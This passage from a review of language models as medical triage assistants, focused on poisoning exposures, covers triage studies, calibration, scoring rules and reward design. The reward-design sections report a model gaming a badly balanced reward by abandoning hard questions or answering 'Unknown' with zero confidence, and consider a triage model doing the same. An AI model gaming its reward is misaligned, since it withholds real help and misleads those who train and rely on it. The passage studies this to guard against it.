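Linzmayer and colleagues asked each model about each of the 217 ambiguous cases five times and compared the spread of its answers with the spread among the five physicians. The models' answers generally varied less than the physicians' did, and no model closely matched the physicians. Doctors may therefore disagree about a case even when an assistant gives the same disposition five times in a row.

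When the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the physicians' ratings, it changed its answer in 70 of the 217 cases, but it did not simply adopt the majority rating. An expert then reviewed 20 of the most divisive cases. GPT-5.4 scored 4.75 out of 5 for explaining the source of the disagreement, but the expert agreed with its disposition in only 10 cases and with the physicians' median rating in 6. No single reference label would be fair in such cases. A model that can identify the uncertain fact could be more useful if it asked the user about it before choosing a disposition.

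### Similar rankings, different cut-offs

In psychiatric cases, almost all errors went in the opposite direction. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, tested 15 chatbots on 112 vignettes covering 28 situations, each written at four levels of urgency: routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and immediate assessment. GPT-5.4 wrote the vignettes and a psychiatrist checked them.

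The chatbots made 763 over-triage errors and 23 under-triage errors. They over-triaged 54% of the routine cases, 80% of those that needed assessment within a week, and 48% of those that needed it within 24 to 48 hours. The under-triage errors were all emergencies that a chatbot put in the 24-to-48-hour group, and they made up 5.5% of the 415 emergency trials. In many of these, the chatbot's response mentioned that the person was deteriorating badly but treated this as less urgent because there was no active suicidal intent or violence. ChatGPT Health had made a similar mistake when it treated the asthma patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

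A chatbot can get these cases wrong by misjudging which people are in more danger, or by ranking them correctly but putting the cut-offs between urgency levels in the wrong places. Suppose two chatbots both rank Anna's case as the most urgent, followed by Ben's and then Carla's. If one sends Anna and Ben to emergency care and the other sends only Anna, they differ in their cut-offs, not their ranking.

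Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the 15 chatbots differed mostly in this second way. They ranked the vignettes similarly, though their accuracy ranged from 42% to 72%. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to over-triage more, as expected if their cut-offs were lower. Their stated confidence was high for all 23 missed emergencies, so it did not help identify these errors.

The researchers then worked out a relabelling rule for each chatbot that shifted its answers up or down in urgency without changing their order. They fitted the rules to one set of messages and tested them on differently worded messages about the same vignettes. Accuracy improved, and the chatbots caught as many emergencies as before. The researchers have not shown that the rules work for new cases.

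Relabelling can also replace some errors with others that a summary doesn't show. For example, a chatbot might triage 28 people who need assessment within a week, labelling 6 correctly and putting the other 22 in the 24-to-48-hour group. Of another 28 who need assessment within 24 to 48 hours, it might label 15 correctly and call 13 emergencies. If a developer changes every "24 to 48 hours" to "within a week", the change corrects 22 answers but makes 15 others wrong. Accuracy rises and emergency detection stays the same, but those 15 people now get advice that isn't urgent enough.

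Moving a cut-off can therefore reduce over-triage only if the chatbot ranks cases well by urgency, and the developer needs to check every triage level afterwards. If the chatbot ranks a dangerous exposure below a harmless one, no cut-off will put both at the right level.

### When members of the public use the chatbot

All these models received complete, well-organised messages. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens without such messages. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios to handle as if they were at home, and randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or a control group that could use any other source, such as a search engine. Participants named the conditions they suspected and chose one of five dispositions, from self-care to an ambulance.

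When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time and chose the right disposition 56% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right disposition less than 45% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing dispositions and worse at naming conditions. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the scenarios were.

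Information was lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when tested without users. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete message, and the user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Second, many users who had seen a relevant condition left it out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of which were correct, and users were not much better than chance at picking out the right ones.

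Small differences in wording also affected the advice people received. Two people sent language models very similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other to get emergency care.

The models' exam scores did not predict these problems. On multiple-choice questions about the same conditions, the models sometimes scored above 80% in areas where their users scored below 20%. Simulated users, played by a language model, also did better than the real participants, and their results were only weakly related to the participants' results.

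The models alone scored only 56% on triage, and participants using them scored below 45%. This drop is much smaller than the drop in naming conditions. The participants were acting out a written scenario, using models that are now old. A parent with a real child can look again, count tablets and describe what is happening, but may also be too frightened to read a long reply. The experiment can't show whether newer models that ask better questions would close the gap.

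### Newer models

Recent models recognise emergencies better in tests with complete messages. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4, on 50 vignettes about urgent urinary and genital problems. In August 2026, they submitted each vignette to each chatbot three times in Chinese, with no instructions about how to answer. Two urologists classified the 900 replies.

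The replies recommended the right level of care 89% of the time. Four of the six chatbots caught every emergency, Kimi 3.0 caught 99% and Claude Opus 4.8 caught 93%. The chatbots also kept 96% to 100% of non-emergency cases out of the emergency department. They were less reliable at telling who needed an appointment and who could stay at home, and got 52% to 88% of home-care cases right.

Repeating each vignette exposed errors that a single run could have missed. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a non-emergency answer at least once for 3 of the 25 emergency vignettes. The urologists also judged that 3.1% of all replies contained a dangerous error, such as unsafe advice on self-treatment, so scoring only the recommended level of care would miss some hazards.

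Results are worse for breathing problems. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (November 2026), ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8, and Grok 4.1 in 11. Across all cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged and over-triaged about equally often, while Grok under-triaged nearly twice as often as it over-triaged.

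### Why the errors point in different directions

The proportion of emergencies in a test can by itself determine whether an assistant looks too relaxed or too cautious. An assistant that under-triages 20% of emergencies and over-triages 10% of harmless cases makes twice as many under-triage errors as over-triage errors in an evenly split test, so it looks too relaxed. If only 20 of 1,000 cases are emergencies, the same assistant makes 4 under-triage errors and 98 over-triage errors, so it looks too cautious. Half of the clear AcuityBench cases are emergencies, compared with a quarter of the psychiatric vignettes. The type of emergency also affects results. For example, ChatGPT Health performed differently on stroke and asthma.

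The answer format affects how definite a model's advice is. Long conversational replies can include a mild opening and a list of conditions, which helps explain the under-triage in AcuityBench. Free-text answers can still be clear. When Weilnhammer and colleagues asked for a one-sentence recommendation in free text, the chatbots recommended immediate assessment for 96% of emergencies and under-triaged only 1.4% of all cases. Scoring also affects the results. The urologists counted advice to go to the emergency department "as soon as possible" as emergency care, and their scale had no 24-to-48-hour level for cautious replies.

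A coarse scale can make the same models look much better. In *The Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Frontier Large Language Models*, Sorich, Mangoni and colleagues (2024) asked only whether cases were urgent, which included both those needing the emergency department and those needing a doctor within a day. Three models were right 92% of the time, about the same as doctors.

Reference labels are uncertain most often in the middle of the scale, where many of the errors occur. When 50 clinicians rated the psychiatric vignettes, any two of them agreed on the level of care only 63% of the time. Some of the 763 over-triage errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements, although the chatbots also leaned towards over-triage when scored against the clinicians' ratings. Results also depend on how researchers score phone calls, as they did for the poisoning tools. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence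 for Patient Self-Triage*, a small British comparison, the NHS 111 online tool referred a patient with a sudden eye emergency to a nurse by phone, which the researchers scored as under-triage.

The results conflict partly because they come from different generations of models. In *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD*, ChatGPT 3.5 gave unsafe advice for 15 of 37 real emergency-department patients and was never too cautious. ChatGPT 4.0 gave unsafe advice for 8 and was too cautious once. Progress since then has been uneven. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared an older and a newer model in each of four families, and the newer model's detection rate for emergencies ranged from 4 percentage points lower to 7 points higher than the older model's.

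The product built around a model can affect triage as much as the model's generation. GPT-5-mini over-triaged 13% of the home-care cases in AcuityBench, one of the lowest rates of the 12 models. ChatGPT Health, which ran on a version of the same model, over-triaged 65% of the home-care cases in the Mount Sinai test. The two tests also used different cases and instructions, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the product.

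## How language models perform on poisoning questions

Researchers have tested language models on toxicology since early 2023, mostly with exam questions and hospital cases. These tests mix three abilities: identifying the poison from a patient's symptoms, advising a clinician on treatment, and telling a layperson where to go. A parent who finds a toddler with an open bottle of paracetamol needs the last, because the parent already knows the poison from the label and the hospital handles treatment.

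### Naming the poison

*Comparative Accuracy of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Complex Toxic Exposures* (Brown, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 25 complex or rare cases chosen by a panel of medical faculty. Perplexity, Gemini and OpenEvidence, a medical search tool for clinicians, each diagnosed 24 cases correctly (96%). The other four models diagnosed 22 or 23 correctly (88% to 92%). The best and worst models were two cases apart, a difference that could easily be chance. A model with one error in 25 cases could still have a true error rate as high as 20%. One of the models, GPT-4, was already several generations old when the researchers presented these results in May 2026.

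Identifying the poison is most useful when nobody knows what the patient took. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Emergency Toxicology* (Yong, Tung and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient in Turkey who became restless and began hallucinating two hours after drinking a herbal tea. No botanist was available, so the doctors asked Gemini to identify a seed from the plant. Gemini identified it as *Datura stramonium*, or thorn apple, and the doctors used that answer to treat the patient successfully. A botanist later confirmed the identification. This is a single success, and doctors may be less likely to write up a case in which a chatbot named the wrong plant.

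Like those doctors, a parent whose child has eaten an unknown berry or a loose pill has to identify the substance. In most household exposures, though, the label names the product, and the difficulty is working out the amount and time of exposure and deciding what to do next.

In the first months of ChatGPT, the toxicologists Abdel-Messih and Kamel Boulos (2023), in *ChatGPT in Clinical Toxicology*, gave it a typical case of poisoning by an organophosphate, a type of insecticide. It answered all their questions well, but the written case already included the patient's history and signs. They called the case "very straightforward" and wrote that the pressing difficulty in practice is taking the history and finding the right signs.

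### Advising a clinician

Scores on toxicology exams rose quickly between 2024 and 2025. Nogué-Xarau (2024) found that four chatbots each answered more than half of a set of toxicology questions correctly, and did better after some questions were reworded. *Emergency Medicine Assistants in the Field of Toxicology* (Bedel, Bedel and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and Gemini repeatedly over 20 days on 20 multiple-choice questions from an emergency medicine textbook. GPT-3.5 averaged 9.9 correct answers and Gemini 11.3, while 28 doctors, nearly all still in training, averaged 9.8. GPT-3.5 got five of the questions wrong all 20 times, so getting the same answer again is weak evidence that it is right.

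By January 2025, free chatbots were outscoring experienced clinicians on toxicology exam questions. Nogué-Xarau, Ríos-Guillermo and Amigó-Tadin (2026), in *Toxicology questions in Spanish medical licensing exams (MIR)*, gave seven chatbots 44 questions from the exam that Spanish doctors take to enter specialist training. The chatbots got a median of 41 right, compared with 32 for thirty members of a toxicology working group, all from emergency or intensive care.

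The comparison was somewhat unfair to the clinicians, who could not look anything up and left a median of 3.5 questions blank. Nearly half the questions were about side effects of medicines rather than poisoning. Each question also included the facts needed to answer it and four answer choices, while a parent's question usually includes neither.

Chatbots can also sound like experts. In *Comparing answers of artificial intelligence systems and clinical toxicologists*, 24 toxicology experts read answers to ten poisoning questions, some written by chatbots and some by toxicologists. In about a quarter of 240 assessments of chatbot answers, the experts thought a toxicologist had certainly or probably written the answer. They rated the writing and the apparent level of knowledge, but a well-written, knowledgeable answer can still direct someone to the wrong level of care.

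Tests with simulated patients come closer to clinical work. In *Assessing the Performance of ChatGPT in Medical Toxicology Through Simulated Case Scenarios*, Altundağ, Korkut and colleagues scored ChatGPT-4o on ten cases for stabilising the patient, making the diagnosis, and planning treatment and follow-up. It averaged 90.88%, passing nine cases and being graded "improvable" on the tenth. Its average rose to 97.22% on a second test. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT could become a "next-generation poison information center". Their test doesn't support that conclusion, because it measured advice on managing patients, while much of a poison centre's work is recognising callers who don't need medical treatment.

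*Clinical Management of Wasp Stings Using Large Language Models* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is larger but harder to interpret, because its summary conflicts with its detailed scores. On 21 August 2024 the lead researcher put 50 questions to Claude Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and two versions of ERNIE Bot, a chatbot made by the Chinese company Baidu. Eight experts then rated the answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy and completeness. The summary gives averages of 4.7 for Claude and 4.5 for ChatGPT. But the experts gave ChatGPT the top mark in only 111 of 800 ratings, so its average could not have exceeded 4.14 even if every other rating had been a 4. The summary also ranks ERNIE Bot 4.0 above version 3.5, while the detailed scores show the reverse.

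Pan and colleagues wanted to know whether language models could help clinicians manage serious stings. They cite a death rate of up to 37% in Sichuan among severe cases with more than 30 stings, and note that about half of all people are stung by a bee or wasp at least once. Claude scored highest in nine of the ten subject areas, but ERNIE Bot 3.5 did slightly better on basic knowledge. On 20 complex clinical cases, Claude averaged 4.79 for accuracy, compared with 3.5 for ERNIE Bot 3.5. The study does not report how often a model would send someone with one sore, swollen sting to hospital.

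In the comparison by Brown and colleagues, the models' initial treatment plans scored between 84% and 100%. GPT-4 sometimes added specific drug doses or antidote details that needed careful checking. Unlike a hospital doctor, a parent usually can't check a dose before giving it.

### Directing a layperson

Few studies have tested what a chatbot would tell someone at the scene. *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in First-Aid Scenario Recognition and Management* (West, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on five first-aid scenarios, including an opioid overdose, three times each. Both models got perfect scores for recognising the emergency and for advising when to get professional help.

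Those scores were easy to get. All five scenarios were emergencies, so a model could not lose marks for over-triage. The researchers also asked, "When should professional medical assistance be sought?", which suggests that the person needs it. They told both models to answer as experts in first aid and emergency medicine, which a frightened relative is unlikely to do. A single researcher scored the answers, and Claude had written the first drafts of the scenarios, which may have helped Claude's score.

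GPT-4o recognised the opioid overdose and advised getting help, but it did not recommend naloxone, which can restore breathing before an ambulance arrives. It scored 1 out of 2 for first aid in that scenario, while Claude scored 2. A test that scored only the advice on where and how urgently to seek care would have given both models full marks.

Doctors had found the same omission two years earlier. In *Accuracy of Prospective Assessments of 4 Large Language Model Chatbot Responses* (2024), five emergency physicians graded answers that the free versions of four chatbots gave in November 2023. The ten questions were written in the kind of language patients use, and one was about a drug overdose. The overdose answers were among the most accurate, with 70% of ratings in the top category for accuracy, but the physicians listed missing naloxone advice among the significant omissions. They also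 found that advice on when to seek urgent care was often incomplete.

A model can identify an emergency correctly and still give the wrong instructions. *ChatGPT, Can You Help Me Save My Child's Life?* tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 22 emergencies, most of them in children. The models made the correct diagnosis 94% of the time but reliably advised calling emergency services in only 12 of the 22 cases. In three cases, they told parents to use advanced life-support techniques. These were not specifically poisoning cases, and both models are now very old, but a poisoning test that scored only diagnosis would miss the same problem.

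The review *Large language models in patient education* describes a test of ChatGPT-3.5 on venomous snakebites. The chatbot gave clear first-aid advice and stressed urgent care, but some of its information was outdated and it could not account for regional differences in snake species.

The table shows which abilities the main poisoning studies tested.

| Study | Naming the poison or condition | Advising a clinician | Directing a layperson |
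|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Altundağ and colleagues | In part | Yes | No |
| Pan and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| West and colleagues | Yes | No | One overdose, already an emergency |
| *Accuracy of Prospective Assessments of 4 Large Language Model Chatbot Responses* | No | No | One overdose question |

### Why severe cases say little about harmless ones

A test needs harmless cases to detect over-triage. If every case needs hospital care, an assistant that sends everyone to hospital scores as well as one that can reliably tell a bite of crayon from a handful of iron tablets.

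Ordinary poison-centre work differs greatly from a set of rare cases. *Exposures and Suspected Intoxications to Pharmacological and Non-Pharmacological Agents in Children* covers 11,996 consultations about children under 15 at an Italian poison centre from 2015 to 2021. The centre advised watching the child at home in 68.6% of them, so a random sample of 25 would contain about 17 children who could stay at home. Health professionals made some of the consultation calls, including 70% of those about children aged 12 to 14. The share of children who could stay at home was probably higher among calls from parents.

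Testing on rare cases may favor models that tend to over-triage. Every case in the comparison of seven models involved a poisoning that was hard to diagnose, so a model could do well by suspecting something serious and unusual. The same suspicion could lead it to over-triage a toddler who has licked some hand cream. A good model might handle both kinds of case, but its score on the rare ones can't show that.

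High scores on severe cases are also weak evidence that a model avoids under-triage. A model could identify every visibly ill patient and still reassure the parents of a child who swallowed iron tablets half an hour ago but seems well.

The California Poison Control System's list of common "Is this bad?" questions, published by Lassen News, would make a more relevant test. It covers medication mistakes, alcohol taken with prescription drugs, household items swallowed by children, cleaning products, cannabis edibles and nicotine. Some of these exposures are harmless and others are urgent, and the same product can often be either, depending on the dose.

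### What general triage tests can add

No published study seems to have measured both under-triage and over-triage by language models on ordinary household exposures, or to have compared a chatbot's triage advice with a poison centre's on the same cases, as the 800-case comparison did for two rule-based tools.

No published study seems to have tested AI search summaries or voice assistants on exposure questions either. The nearest thing to evidence about search summaries is the surge in calls to French poison centres, which *À cause de l'IA, les centres antipoison sont saturés* (Jonniaux, 2026) also links to Google's summaries. The surge suggests over-triage, but poison centres' records can't show how many poisoned people read a reassuring summary and stayed at home.

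General triage tests can suggest where chatbots might make errors on poisoning questions. Linzmayer and colleagues found that all 12 models they tested gave less urgent advice in conversation than when choosing from a list. This probably applies to poisoning too, because it concerns how models write their answers. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that ChatGPT Health had trouble with less dramatic emergencies. The same may be true of poisoning, though nobody seems to have tested this.

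Another general test suggests a way to reduce over-triage. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, gave models brief intake notes like those nurses use in telephone triage. Models that chose the disposition themselves had over-triage rates of up to 50% on part of the dataset. In the researchers' own system, a model instead selected the relevant nursing guideline and answered the questions in it. On the same cases, this system's over-triage rate was at most 2%, and under-triage stayed low.

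Poison centres already have guidelines with explicit questions and thresholds, so this method might work well for exposures. But the researchers work for the company that built the system, and an intake note is a better-organised starting point than a parent's first message.

Error rates from general triage tests can't be carried over to poisoning. Most of these tests offer no equivalent of "call a poison centre", which is the right advice for many uncertain exposures but unnecessary for a bite of crayon. Chatbots may also have learned to add a hotline number whenever someone mentions swallowing something, because so many web pages do. If so, they would miss fewer poisonings and prompt more unnecessary calls than their results on chest pain or headaches would suggest. Nobody has measured whether, or how strongly, chatbots tend to do this.

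General tests and poisoning tests both usually supply the important facts, so they rarely test whether a model would ask for them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a July 2026 exchange in which someone typed "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" into ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5, and it immediately gave a long answer about possible causes, food poisoning symptoms and how to drink safely. The paper asks whether a model would look for a fact that the patient doesn't know is important, such as a medicine they are taking.

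Bruce Ruck, who manages the New Jersey poison centre, similarly says in Rutgers' *Even AI Knows Its Limits* that the most important information sometimes emerges only in conversation. Someone who has taken too much paracetamol for a toothache could ask about food poisoning in exactly the same words as someone who has it. To recognise the overdose, the chatbot would have to ask what else they had swallowed. A test that names the drug in its opening line can't show whether the chatbot would ask.

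## Training a model to judge urgency

A model that gives poor triage advice may rank cases wrongly by urgency, or it may rank them well but have its cut-off in the wrong place. A developer can move the cut-off without retraining the model, but improving the ranking takes better questions, better training data or a better model.

### Ranking and cut-offs

Suppose ten children have each been exposed to a possible poison, and three of them need hospital care. Two models rank the children from most to least at risk. Model A ranks the three who need hospital care first, third and sixth, while Model B ranks them first, second and fourth. The developer then chooses how many children to send to hospital, starting from the top of the list.

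| Children sent | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 missed, 1 needless trip | 1 missed, no needless trips |
| 4 | 1 missed, 2 needless trips | None missed, 1 needless trip |
| 6 | None missed, 3 needless trips | None missed, 3 needless trips |

With model A, sending six children instead of two prevents both misses but adds two needless trips. Switching from model A to model B while still sending four children prevents one miss and one needless trip.

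The *AUC* (area under the curve), a common measure of ranking, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen serious case above a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random ranking averages 0.5. Model A scores 0.81 and model B 0.95. The AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off, so it can't show how many children a model will miss in use.

*ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,013 simulated triage conversations based on real emergency-department records. Each model scored the five levels of the Emergency Severity Index, which nurses use to rate arriving patients from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Claude Fable 5 ranked patients best, with an average AUC of 0.763, but under-triaged 41% of them. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, had an AUC of only 0.630 but under-triaged the fewest patients, 34%, probably because it favoured the urgent levels.

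Gemini 3 Flash seems to have had a misplaced cut-off for level 1 in another test on the same scale. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) reports that the model put 78% of level 1 patients in level 2. It used level 1 for only 1.6% of patients, although 16.8% belonged there. Moving the cut-off would help only if the model ranked level 1 patients as more urgent than level 2 patients.

A model that misjudges urgency may rank cases poorly by risk, or it may use the wrong cut-off for calling a case urgent. To find out which, a developer can have the model estimate the risk in each test case and then try every cut-off. If one cut-off gives acceptable rates of both under-triage and over-triage, and still does on new cases, the ranking is good enough. This check is worth doing before any retraining because the 15 chatbots tested on psychiatric cases differed mostly in their cut-offs.

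### Calibration

The cut-off formula uses the probability of serious harm, so a wrong probability can lead to wrong advice even when the model ranks cases perfectly by risk. *Calibration* is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match how often harm occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about 2 in 100 of the exposures it rates at 2% cause serious harm. A model whose estimates are all a quarter of the true risk would still rank cases perfectly, but it would rate a child's 6% risk at 1.5% and, with a cut-off of 2%, advise keeping the child at home.

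Good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking. If 2% of exposures are serious, a model that gives every exposure a 2% chance of being serious is perfectly calibrated, but it ranks a swallowed button battery no higher than a bite of crayon.

Researchers often report the *expected calibration error*. They group a model's answers by stated confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the share of correct answers, and average the gaps. Checking calibration for rare harms takes many cases. Among 1,000 exposures with a true risk of 1%, chance alone could produce from 4 to 17 serious outcomes, so a developer couldn't tell a 1% risk from a 1.5% risk.

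### Proper scoring rules

A *proper scoring rule* is a way of grading probabilities under which a model scores best, on average, by stating the true one. The best-known example is the Brier score:

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if serious harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one in ten children with a certain exposure comes to serious harm.

| Stated risk | Penalty if the child is harmed | Penalty if the child is unharmed | Average penalty |
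|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The average penalty is lowest when the model's estimate is the true risk, 10%. In general, if the true risk is *p* and the estimate is *q*, the average penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. Squaring the gap between probability and outcome is essential. Without squaring, the average penalty would be 0.18 for an estimate of 10% and only 0.10 for an estimate of 0%, so training would favor an estimate of no risk.

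The Brier score is less useful when harm is rare. If the true risk is 2% and the model states 0.1%, its average penalty is less than 2% higher than if it had stated the true risk, so training does little to correct an error that could keep a poisoned child at home. The *logarithmic score*, another proper rule, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Under that rule, the same error raises the average penalty by about 42%.

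### Using a score as a reward

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The usual score, or reward, is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) warns that this reward is likely to produce an overconfident model.

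Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence in each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. At 50% confidence, the scores are 0.75 and −0.25.

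They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that came with background paragraphs. In two-thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. The trained model had an expected calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the same model trained with the usual reward, and accuracy was almost the same (62% and 63%). Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUC of 0.69 compared with 0.50. Telling the conventionally trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only to 0.34.

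On six other sets of questions, calibration error was 0.21 with the new reward and 0.46 with the usual one. An average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is far too large for a cut-off of 2%, so an assistant for exposures would need this training on exposure cases. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

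A model can exploit a badly balanced reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small model with the Brier penalty alone, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. A model can avoid that penalty entirely by answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. When they rewarded correct answers but doubled the Brier penalty, the model got the most reward by giving up on any question it had less than an even chance of answering correctly. On questions with missing paragraphs, its accuracy was 53% on easy ones and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% under the usual reward.

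A triage model could exploit such a reward by giving poor advice and reporting low confidence in it. A developer can prevent this by asking for the probability that the child will come to serious harm instead of the probability that the advice is right, because the model can't change the outcome of a past case by answering badly. Experts would have to judge whether children who received treatment would have come to harm without it. If every case has such a label, the developer can train the model directly on the labels with a proper score, without reinforcement learning. *Narrow Decision Models* recommends reinforcement learning when the developer can see only the result of the action taken.

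### Rewards that weigh the two errors

A developer can also base the reward on the disposition itself and penalize a miss more heavily than a needless alarm. The earlier assistant handles 1,000 exposures, misses one of 20 serious cases and sends 98 people to hospital needlessly. The table compares its total penalty with that of a model that sends everyone to hospital.

| Penalty for a miss | Penalty for a needless alarm | The assistant | Everyone to hospital |
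|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 148 | 980 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,098 | 980 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

If the reward doesn't penalise needless alarms, no policy can score higher than sending everyone to hospital. This policy is also very easy to learn, because it requires no knowledge of poisons. A small penalty for needless alarms may not be enough to prevent it, as the second row shows. Similarly, if the reward ignores the burden of a phone call, the model will learn to give everyone the poison centre's number.

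*CRS-Triage* (2026) describes this trade-off in a model for emergency departments. Raising the penalty for under-triage consistently reduced it but increased over-triage, and the researchers found a penalty ratio of 3 to 1 to be a practical compromise. By the cut-off formula, that ratio corresponds to a cut-off of 25% risk, which is far too high for deciding whether to send a child from home to hospital. *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (2026) scored triage programs on overall accuracy and on the share of emergencies they caught, so a program that sent everyone to hospital would score badly on accuracy.

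The share of serious cases in the training data also affects the probabilities a model learns. If half the training cases are serious but only 2% of exposures in actual use are, a case the model rates at 50% has a true risk of about 2%. The developer has to train on a realistic mix or correct the probabilities afterwards.

A proper score can also reflect how serious each kind of error is. Tan and colleagues describe scores that average over many possible cut-offs, weighting some more heavily than others. For exposures, a developer could put most of the weight on cut-offs between 0.1% and 10%. The score would then penalize errors in the stated risk most where they are likely to change the advice, and the model would still score best by stating the true risk.

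Human raters can push a model towards under-triage or over-triage. In a common form of chatbot training, people compare two answers to the same question, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The raters judge the wording without knowing what happened to the person exposed. If they prefer comforting answers, the model will drift towards under-triage, and the raters will rarely notice because most exposures are harmless. Raters who worry about blame may instead prefer any answer that sends the person to hospital, which would push the model towards over-triage. Nobody seems to have measured either effect on exposure questions.

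A developer can limit both effects by taking the disposition from expert labels and asking raters only which of two answers with the same disposition is clearer. Grading criteria written by doctors, as in OpenAI's HealthBench, also leave less room for personal taste.

### Supplying the triage rules

ALLMTS, the guideline-based system built by Janiszewski and colleagues, uses 314 telephone-triage guidelines for adults, each of which lists yes-or-no questions from most to least urgent. GPT-5.2 answers the questions from the intake note. A fixed rule then selects the disposition attached to the first "yes", so the model doesn't set the cut-off.

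The researchers tested the system on 566 invented cases with 14 possible dispositions. It was right 95% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-5.2 alone and 50% for GPT-5.2 with web search. The system reduced over-triage from 44% with GPT-5.2 alone to 2%, and under-triage from 10% to 4%, without trading one kind of error for the other. When GPT-5.2 read the chosen guideline and picked a disposition itself, it was right 90% of the time, so most of the gain came from having the right guideline.

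GPT-5.2's errors were mostly consistent. In ten runs on 50 of the cases, scored on a coarser five-level scale, it got 12 cases wrong every time, so taking its most common answer would not have corrected them.

The test favoured the system because the publisher of the guidelines wrote each case to test a particular question in them. On two outside sets of vignettes, the system's accuracy fell to 41% and 58%. Clinical experts judged that those vignettes lacked detail and that a clarifying question was needed to reach a disposition.

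ALLMTS can't ask such a question, and it treats anything the note doesn't mention as absent. This would be dangerous for exposures. If a mother didn't mention that the tablets were extended-release or that her son had also had a dose that morning, the system would treat both as false. A version for exposures would need a third answer, "unknown", that prompts a question. It would also need guidelines for children, product data and dose thresholds for each country. The researchers are developing an interactive version with an "unknown" answer.

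### Fine-tuning on nurses' decisions

*Fine-tuning* is further training on examples of a particular task. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B mainly on 117,247 records from one children's hospital. Each record paired a short case summary with the severity level a triage nurse had chosen. The researchers then tested the model on 353 other cases from the same hospital.

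| Model | Disagreed with the nurse | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before fine-tuning | 51.7% | 20.7% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning | 25.9% | 13.4% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 7.4% | 49.6% |

Fine-tuning reduced both under-triage and over-triage, but GPT-4o, a much larger and now old model, still under-triaged about half as often as the fine-tuned model. If all errors of the same kind count equally, the fine-tuned model is better only when under-triage is less than about six times as bad as over-triage. If under-triage is 50 times as bad, GPT-4o is the better choice, even though it disagreed with the nurses more than twice as often. A fine-tuned version of BERT, a far smaller and older language model, disagreed with the nurses in 29.3% of cases, so much of the benefit probably came from the hospital's data.

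The nurses' decisions are also an imperfect standard, and a model that matched them perfectly would repeat their mistakes. Doctors have reviewed 100 of the test cases so far and agreed with the nurse in 74.

For exposures, the nearest equivalent would be to fine-tune a model on poison-centre records, which would also teach it the specialists' worst-case assumptions. The training set would need to include mental-health cases and children so ill that they bypassed triage. Aljohani and colleagues excluded both groups, so their data may lack teenagers who overdosed deliberately and toddlers who were unconscious. Their summaries also included vital signs and examination findings, which parents usually can't provide. Without vital signs, the fine-tuned model disagreed with the nurses in 29.8% of cases.

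### Reinforcement learning on poisoning cases

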